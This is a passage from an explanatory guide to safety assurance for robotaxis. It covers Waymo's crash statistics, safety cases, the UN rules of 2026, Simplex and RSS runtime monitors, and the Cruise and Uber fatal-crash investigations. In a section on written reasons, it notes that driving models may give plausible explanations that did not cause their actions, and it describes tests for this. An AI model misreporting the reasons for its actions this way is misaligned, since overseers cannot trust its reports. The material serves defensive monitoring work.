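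It is reasonable to assume that evidence from an earlier version still holds for parts that did not change. Evidence about the brakes, the sensors or a hard-coded speed limit carries over if the new version uses them in the same way. The assumption is much less safe for the network itself, since retraining can make it worse at things it used to do well. Miles driven by earlier versions also count for less if the operating domain has grown.

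Engineers can discount old evidence instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. Suppose they have good reason to think the new version is at most twice as dangerous as the old one. After 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound for the old version is three deaths per 100 million miles, so the bound for the new one is six. Fleet data can support the factor of two for minor collisions, because each version has about 17 of them and a doubling would probably show. Applying the same factor to deaths assumes that minor and fatal crashes rise and fall together, which may be false, since a version could become better at parking and worse at seeing motorcycles. The safety case should state the factor and the reason for it, so that a consultant can challenge both.

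### What the largest driverless fleet has shown

Among driverless fleets that have been compared in detail with human drivers, Waymo's has the largest published safety record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compared this record with human driving in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. By its count, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (82% fewer), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. In its previous update, Waymo (2026) described the comparison group as human drivers in the same areas over the same period.

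These percentages imply about 1,025 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, a difference far too large to be luck. The figure for serious crashes is based on far fewer events. Waymo estimated in June that its cars, at more than four million miles a week, prevented one such crash every eight days, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would have had about 60 serious crashes over the whole distance and Waymo about three. With a count of three, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%, which is still large.

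Waymo's record is only now becoming long enough to be informative about deaths alone. At the 2023 national rate, we would expect 3.4 deaths in 271 million miles. Having no deaths over that distance would be just enough to rule out the human rate, but having even one would not. The national rate also includes rural roads, where Waymo's cars seldom drive.

Data from a single city can be too sparse to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo as saying that human drivers in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the same miles, while Waymo had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of also having none.

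Quartz (2026) reports analysts' complaint that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Comparing them with human drivers in the same areas partly answers this, but the result doesn't carry over to country roads or cities with snow. Critics also object that Waymo compiles the figures itself, but Quartz notes that the research included work with the reinsurer Swiss Re and was peer reviewed, and that Waymo has to report its crashes to federal authorities.

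An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles (1.28 against 4.06 per million miles), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The objection is reasonable, because Waymo's count of every contact in California gives 6.0 collisions per million miles, so the institute must have counted a much narrower set. A comparison is fair only if both sides use the same definition of a crash. Results should also be checked by city before relying on an average, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans,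 Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception.

Counting injuries per mile also favours robotaxis because they often drive empty. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty robotaxi has nobody aboard to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. Airbag deployments depend much less on how many people are in the car, and in the March data they were also down by 82%. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Most of those victims would have been outside the car, so empty cars would have had little effect on these figures.

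The record as a whole is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. It is much weaker evidence about the next version, because it averages over every version Waymo has run. The company accepts this distinction, since it calls the record "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by its safety case.

### Building the safety case

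A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this version is acceptably safe in this operating domain", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check. One branch for the invented operator might look like this:

- **Claim:** the version does not endanger or obstruct funeral processions in the city.
- **Argument:** the operator keeps its cars off processions' routes, and a car that meets one anyway stops and requests remote assistance.
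- **Evidence:** the agreement with funeral directors, the routing logs, and the results of the paired scenes.
- **Assumption:** funeral directors report every procession, including late changes of route.

The assumption is the weakest part, so it needs a warning sign that the operator can count after release, in this case the number of processions that cars meet without advance notice. If the engineers expected two a year and the cars meet two in the first week, the claim is no longer supported, even though nobody has been hurt.

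Evidence about a learned system goes out of date quickly. Retraining doesn't affect the agreement with funeral directors, but the scene results apply only to the version that was tested. A consultant can check for stale evidence by comparing the version number on every test report with that of the version up for release. If the numbers differ, the report may still be usable, but only with an explicit argument that its results carry over.

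People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. A robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of safe miles faces the same temptation to assume its system is safe. The consultant can counter this by asking what evidence would disprove each main claim and whether anybody has looked for it.

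### What the technical standards add

Traditional car-safety engineering deals mainly with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But even when the hardware works and the code runs as written, a neural network can drive into a pedestrian because it has learned the wrong thing. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers such dangers under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones until there is reason to believe that few remain. The search is the harder job for a learned system, where a hazard like the funeral procession can stay unknown until the first complaint.

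ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends safety engineering to the training data, which developers have to specify, check and maintain much as they would a physical component. For instance, a developer should be able to state how many night-time scenes with cyclists the data need, why that number is enough, and whether the finished data set contains them. The document also calls for a safety argument about the AI component itself and for monitoring once it is in use.

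UL 4600, the standard for judging a safety case, lists many things for developers to consider. For learned parts, these include whether the training data cover the operating domain and whether the test data are separate from the training data. Under the standard, developers should also assess how each change affects the safety case, which for this operator means eight or nine assessments a year.

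Like UL 4600, the two ISO documents leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the consultant still has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for these streets.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules cover systems at Level 3 and above but not ordinary driver assistance, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports.

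The forum approved two parallel texts. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose member countries recognise each other's official approvals.

Their main requirements fit the release process closely:

- **Audited safety management.** The manufacturer must run a system for managing safety from development until after deployment, with periodic internal and external audits.
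- **A safety case.** The manufacturer must show in it that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk in its stated operating domain.
- **In-service monitoring.** The manufacturer must watch how the cars perform, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to update its list of hazards.
- **Data recording.** The car must store safety-relevant data in a form that authorities can retrieve and interpret.

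Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the GTR, explains that authorities would also judge whether a manufacturer's simulations are credible and could demand more tests. A June proposal to amend the text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document what each simulator covers and its limits. A consultant would need that document to check whether the simulated city includes events such as funerals. A May proposal on data recording specified camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. These images would help an investigator see what the car faced, but not why the network chose its path.

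The rules set no acceptable number of crashes. The draft quoted by Sidley states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which no amount of crash-free driving could prove. In practice, the system is compared with a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it defines that driver, and no method would be presumed better than the others. One manufacturer might use crash statistics for attentive drivers, and another a model of how quickly such a driver would brake. A manufacturer could therefore choose a comparison that its version passes. A consultant should find out whether the manufacturer chose its method before or after seeing the results.

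Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This is probably the right choice for software that changes every six weeks, since a developer could train a network to pass any fixed public test. But it puts a heavy burden on the authority's staff, who must be able to judge whether a long safety argument is sound.

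Even basic definitions were still under discussion. According to the same record, the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals among "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the working group put off the question until July. The draft already listed animal behaviours among the situations to consider.

The rules were not yet binding everywhere in late 2026. Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. The United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. The GTR does not change American law by itself because each country that signed the 1998 agreement has to decide whether to adopt all or part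 of it, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. The European Union already had its own approval law for automated driving, with rules on safety management, traffic scenarios, virtual testing and reports from cars in use.

The drafting continues. UNECE's experts sent the forum's November session a guidance document on applying the rules. In October, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

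### Signing off

The manager who signs the release is choosing between the new version and an old one that also has faults. Suppose the old version has a known fault that causes a minor collision every 500,000 miles, and keeping it for another six weeks means about six more collisions. The new version passed every scene that tests for this fault and drove 56,000 supervised miles without a collision. By the rule of three, those miles rule out only a collision rate above one in about 19,000 miles, which is nearly nine times the fleet's usual rate. The rest of the evidence for releasing it has to come from the scene tests and simulations.

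The operator can reduce its risk by sending the new version to 50 cars first while the other 450 keep the old one. Those 50 cars would drive about 48,000 miles in a week, enough to reveal a common fault. Those miles would show little about rare faults, so this trial can't replace the earlier tests.

Before anyone sees the test results, the people in charge should write down which results would stop the release. A team that decides afterwards can nearly always find a reason to call a failed scene unrealistic. If the engineers discover that a test was faulty, they should correct it, run both versions again, and record that they did so.

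The approval should name the version, the operating domain and the person who accepts responsibility. It should also list what the version does badly, what evidence comes from earlier versions, and which events would end the approval. For the invented operator, the weaknesses would include funeral processions that nobody has reported in advance. If the manager refuses to sign an approval that lists this weakness, the consultant should use the hold.

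## Automatic limits and monitors in the car

Once a manager has signed the release, the driving policy chooses a path many times a second, and nobody approves the individual choices. Engineers can still place a second component between the policy and the brakes. If that component is simple enough to check thoroughly and can replace the policy's choice, people keep some control over a network they cannot interpret.

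### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, also called doer and checker. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts. A high-performance controller, which in a car is the learned policy, does the normal driving. A safe controller can do much less, perhaps only slow the car and stop it in its lane. A monitor tracks the car and its surroundings and switches to the safe controller when it detects danger.

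The safe controller doesn't need to be able to finish the trip. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, where the learned controller proposes actions and the monitor determines whether they reach the machine.

The switching rule can be stated exactly. Let R be the set of situations from which the safe controller can always avoid a crash. The learned policy may stay in charge only while

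all situations the car could be in at the next check ⊆ R

Checking only the present situation would be too late, because a car that can still stop now may be unable to stop after another tenth of a second at full power. Engineers have to prove something different about each part:

| Part | What engineers must prove |
|---|---|
| Safe controller | It avoids a crash from every situation in R, under stated assumptions about grip, brakes and other road users |
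| Monitor | It measures the situation accurately and switches in time, whatever the learned policy commands |
| Learned policy | Nothing about its driving, only that it cannot bypass or delay the switch |
| Return to normal driving | Switching back and forth does not itself make the car unstable |

This division of labour suits frequent retraining, because the proof about the safe controller and the monitor still holds for any new version that leaves them and the hardware unchanged. The advantage is smaller if the monitor is itself a trained network, as Waymo's validation layer partly is.

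Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a small rover that a neural network drove along a laboratory corridor. The monitor used only lidar and ran in a part of the computer that the network's software could not tamper with. When an obstacle entered the outermost of three zones, the safe controller capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second, and in the middle zone it lowered the cap to 1 metre per second. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, the caps slowed the rover in the bends and it still finished the course.

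The researchers set the zones' limits by experiment, because the rover slid on the corridor floor, but they did not prove that the zones were large enough. They also kept the side zones small, since larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. The same trade-off applies to a robotaxi in a street lined with parked vans.

Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo (2024), in *Savvy*, think such designs tend to be too conservative, because the car loses everything the network can do whenever the safe controller takes over. They would rather have the network give a cruder answer sooner, so that the car brakes in time for "an obstacle" instead of identifying an elephant too late. They had not yet tested this, but they use the fatal Uber crash of 2018 to show why time matters. The sensors detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact, but the software did not determine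 that the car had to brake until 1.3 seconds before impact.

### A following distance that anyone can check

A monitor needs an exact definition of danger. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas.

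Their simplest rule is for one car following another. It covers a bad case, in which the car ahead brakes hard while the car behind speeds up for a moment before it reacts. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2c

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car ahead. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the car behind may accelerate during it. The car behind then brakes at b or harder, and c is the hardest braking expected from the car ahead.

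Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s².

1. During the response time, the car behind covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s.
2. It then needs 21.5² ÷ 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
3. The car ahead stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres.
4. The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

If the gap becomes too small, the rule also requires the car to brake at b or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead. The car starts from a safe gap. When the gap first becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the required braking, so the car either restores a safe gap or stops without a collision. The same argument applies the next time the gap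 becomes unsafe.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim of RSS as making collision avoidance a mathematical theorem. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that each RSS rule pairs a condition with a response. RSS fits the Simplex design well because the condition can serve as the switching rule and the response as the safe controller.

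The theorem is only as good as the numbers people put into it:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The car behind can brake at only 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| The car behind always brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| The car ahead could stop instantly | 68 m |

An operator that wants its cars to keep up with traffic will be tempted to assume strong brakes and a dry road. But a very cautious setting also causes problems, because other drivers will move into a 43-metre gap and force the car to brake each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulation should set these values. At least everyone can read them, unlike the trade-offs inside a neural network. A consultant should compare the assumed braking with measurements from the operator's own cars, on worn tyres and wet streets.

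### When perception misses the car ahead

The formula takes the position and speed of the car ahead from the perception software. If that software completely misses a lorry stopped in the lane, the monitor has nothing to put into the formula, so it detects no danger and leaves the policy in charge.

Late detection can be almost as bad. If perception detects the stationary lorry at 30 metres, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 metres before it responds. Even braking hard, at 8 m/s², it needs another 25 metres to stop and has only 20, so it hits the lorry at about 9 m/s (20 mph). The theorem is still true, but it applies only when the car has a safe gap, and this car never had one.

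Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car may not respond properly to a danger hidden from its sensors. They would have the car plan for the worst reasonable case when road users may be hidden, such as another car coming round the corner at a plausible speed. To guard against sensing errors, they rely on at least two independent systems being able to detect each object.

Independence between sensor failures is a strong assumption. If a camera system and a radar system each miss one lorry in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same lorry only once in a million. If a tenth of the camera's misses come from conditions that also make the radar miss, both fail about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A separate sensor is also little help if the software discards what it detects. In the 2016 Autopilot crash, according to Tesla's explanation as Shoker and colleagues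 report it, the camera failed to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky, and the radar processing, which ignored overhead signs to prevent false braking, filtered out the lorry as one.

Rules about distance also leave out many reasons a car should respond to. The car that cut through the funeral procession could have kept every gap that RSS requires. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such filters have mainly checked for collisions, road boundaries and feasible manoeuvres. It adds checks on whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its mission and avoid restricted regions. The operator could use such a check to enforce its plan to keep cars off procession routes.

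### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes

Other monitors examine the network and its input. One method compares the embedding of the current scene with embeddings from the training data and raises an alarm if none are close. Another runs several separately trained networks and raises an alarm when their predictions disagree. Engineers can also use the network's own confidence score, but this is a weak safeguard on its own because a network can give a wrong prediction a high score. Nesti and colleagues list uncertainty estimates and unfamiliar-input detection as possible triggers for a Simplex switch, though their rover relied on distances alone.

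An alarm that detects unfamiliar scenes may go off when it sees a bus with a strange advertisement, though such scenes are often harmless. It can also miss danger in a scene that looks familiar, such as a funeral procession, which consists of ordinary cars with their headlights on.

These monitors also depend more on the driving system's version than a distance rule does. Retraining changes the embeddings, so an alarm threshold that worked for the old version may be wrong for the new one. Engineers need to reset and retest the threshold at every release.

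Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Let p be the share of decisions that are dangerous, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless decisions that trigger an alarm. Then

share of alarms that are right = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of dangerous decisions and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. In a million decisions, the results are:

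| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 0.9%. The invented operator has 200 cars running at the busiest time. If each makes one such decision every ten seconds, the monitor raises about 727 alarms an hour, of which about seven are correct. The fleet would block the city's streets if every alarm stopped a car, and human helpers would soon learn to dismiss the requests if every alarm sent them one.

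A second model can help separate correct alarms from false ones. A vision-language model is a natural candidate because it has learned from far more than driving data, and Waymo already runs one beside its main network for unusual scenes. If the second model had the same error rates as the first monitor and made its errors independently, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, the pair would miss about ten dangerous decisions per million instead of five.

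The calculation is optimistic if both models receive the same images from a dirty camera. Time is also limited. If a model takes one second to answer, a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres in that time. The car could slow down on the first alarm and stop only if the second model confirms it, much as the rover's speed caps came before its full stop.

A supplier may advertise "95% detection" without mentioning how rare the danger is. The consultant should ask for the number of false alarms and missed dangers per 1,000 miles on the operator's own streets, because these numbers determine whether anyone can leave the monitor on.

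### Reasons the driving model writes down

Some newer driving models write out a reason for each manoeuvre, such as "slowing because a cyclist is merging". An investigator can read this far more easily than a row of embeddings, but it may not be the real reason.

The easiest test is to compare the model's written plan with the car's path. A monitor in the car can automatically check for contradictions, such as a plan to yield followed by the car speeding up.

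Agreement between a driving model's action and its explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models sometimes justify an answer without mentioning the cue that produced it. For instance, if the correct option in every example they receive is "A", they may start choosing A and give unrelated reasons for it. Similarly, a driving model could slow down because of a shadow and still write a sensible explanation about a cyclist.

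Engineers can test whether a car's stated reason affected what it did by using the same kind of paired scenes that measure tracking. Suppose a car slows in 100 scenes and gives the cyclist as the reason each time, but still slows in 70 of them when the engineers remove the cyclist. The car's explanation matched its action every time, but the cyclist made the difference in only 30 scenes.

They can also keep the scene unchanged and replace the sentence with "the road is clear". If the path never changes, the written reason doesn't affect the driving, and a monitor that checks only the sentence isn't checking what determines the path. Training the model to make its sentences match its paths would improve the result of the first test, but not necessarily the other two. A consultant can use stated reasons as leads in an investigation, but should not accept them in a safety case unless the developer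 has run tests like these.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

When any of these monitors raises an alarm, the car must do something safe, usually stop or pull over. In San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

The fullest public account of the crash is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. It includes a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the report's scattered timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

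| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the robotaxi's lane against the signal, while the robotaxi accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
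| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest with a wheel on her legs |

The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi's software had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. After the collision, it no longer tracked her reliably. The robotaxi braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, which Cruise's engineers had sensibly programmed it to treat as a possible person.

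The fallback logic then failed. Just before the impact, the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. This triggered a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop.

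Exponent identified no hardware or software fault. The manoeuvre ran as designed, in a situation its designers had not allowed for. In Simplex terms, the car was outside R, and no monitor detected this. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact. A crude check on whether the car's wheels were turning together finally stopped it. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

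Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term is too strong, because it means only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. He suspects that public complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars move aside quickly, although the Quinn Emanuel report does not confirm this.

The reviewers disagree somewhat about the first impact. Cruise wrote in a public statement that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had commanded braking at the instant she landed in its lane. No system responds instantly, so this isn't strong evidence that better braking alone would have saved her. Koopman's other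 criticism is more convincing. He points out that the car accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, where California law requires drivers to slow down, and so had less time to react when she reappeared.

### What Cruise disclosed

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began. In meetings with state and federal regulators, Cruise played or tried to play the full 45-second video, but connection problems may have kept the officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Koopman reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that staff felt they had "dodged a bullet" when the regulators did not ask about it. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials did see the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise,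 but they had no power over its permits.

Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video that day, but its written reports one day and ten days after the crash left out the dragging. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then included the dragging in its 30-day report and recalled 950 cars to change their software.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. But later in 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company agreed to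 pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Chapman (2024) reported in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* that Cruise had already agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports.

The admission is a reason for caution about the law firm's conclusion on intent. Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. The firm also excluded the cars' safety from its review, so its main findings cover the meetings in more detail than the fallback logic.

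### Testing the fallback itself

The robotaxi began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be under the car.

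The invented operator has about 150 collisions a year, most of them minor. If the car waited five minutes after each one while a person checked the cameras, the fleet would block a lane for a total of 12.5 hours a year. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing can't wait five minutes, so somebody has to write down the exceptions in advance and decide who may approve them.

Engineers should also test the fallback as thoroughly as ordinary driving. They can stage the same impact with a dummy under the car, with one beside it and with none, then repeat each test with one sensor blocked and an error in the map. The car should stay where it is whenever the software cannot tell the three cases apart.

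## Relying on a person in the driver's seat

With driver assistance, the person behind the wheel is the last safeguard and is supposed to notice the software's mistakes and correct them in time. Robotaxi developers rely on a safety driver in the same way when they test a new version on public roads. A consultant has to judge how often that person will catch a mistake, and clients often overestimate this.

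### Why supervising is harder than driving

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, and then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. That person gets less practice than before and has to take over in the hardest situations. Bainbridge also cited research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens.

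The difficulty grows as the software improves:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors that the driver misses

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles. Its driver is used to errors and misses only one in 100, so the car crashes every 100,000 miles. A better version makes an error every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses one in five. That car crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often, although its software makes a tenth as many errors. These figures are invented, and with a small enough drop in attention the better version would be safer. But a client can't predict the new version's crash rate by assuming that drivers will catch the same share of errors as they did with the old one.

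Drivers describe this relaxation themselves. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Tesla owner who had "gotten comfortable with it over time" and no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Others thought the automation made them more alert, because they could look further ahead once they no longer had to keep the car in its lane. Automation may affect the same driver in both ways on different days.

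People can also lose track of which parts of the driving the car is handling. In many cars, the automation controls steering and speed separately, so a driver may override one while the other stays on. A driver who believes the car will brake, when it is only steering, has no reason to press the brake pedal.

### Seconds and metres

Researchers measure takeover time from the moment a car asks for help, or a hazard appears, until the driver steers or brakes. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 experiments and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with the averages of individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover, and later when they were holding a phone or tablet. A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia also found that drivers busy with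 something else took over less well. Calvert and colleagues cite a range of two to 26 seconds. The upper end is so high partly because some experiments let drivers take over at their own pace.

At 65 mph, a car covers 29 metres per second. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the car travels about 73 metres before it starts to brake. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², takes another 53 metres, so the car needs about 125 metres to stop. If the driver takes six seconds, it needs about 227 metres.

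An average of 2.7 seconds is a poor basis for a safety argument, because many drivers are slower than average. Most of the experiments also used an alert to prompt the driver to act. When software fails silently, for example by not detecting a motorcyclist, the driver must first notice that something is wrong.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The best-documented failure of a supervising driver led to the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

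| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did | Where the test driver was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 44 mph | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Began to look down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Down |
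| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Down, then up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | At the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Handed over control as she turned the wheel | At the road |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber used motorised dummies to train its test drivers to expect such pedestrians, so the company knew about the hazard.

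Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to take over during the pause, but the car didn't alert her. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car slowed gently.

Removing the pause would not have been enough, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation suggests that a car braking under that limit from 1.2 seconds out would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done much better. In Volvo's simulations, a car using it avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in independent track tests the system also avoided a dummy or slowed the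 car sharply. Uber had switched the system off during automated driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's own.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was about 107 metres from the pedestrian when the software detected her. At 44 mph, a driver who responded in 2.5 seconds would have covered 50 metres, and the car could then have stopped in about 22 more on that road surface. To stop in time, the driver needed to notice the pedestrian at least 3.6 seconds before impact. Police found that an officer in the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away, although the officer in the car was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

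### The driver, the company and the prosecutors

The test driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

She was trained and generally able to respond. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that the automation was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. But the design depended on her noticing a danger without an alert.

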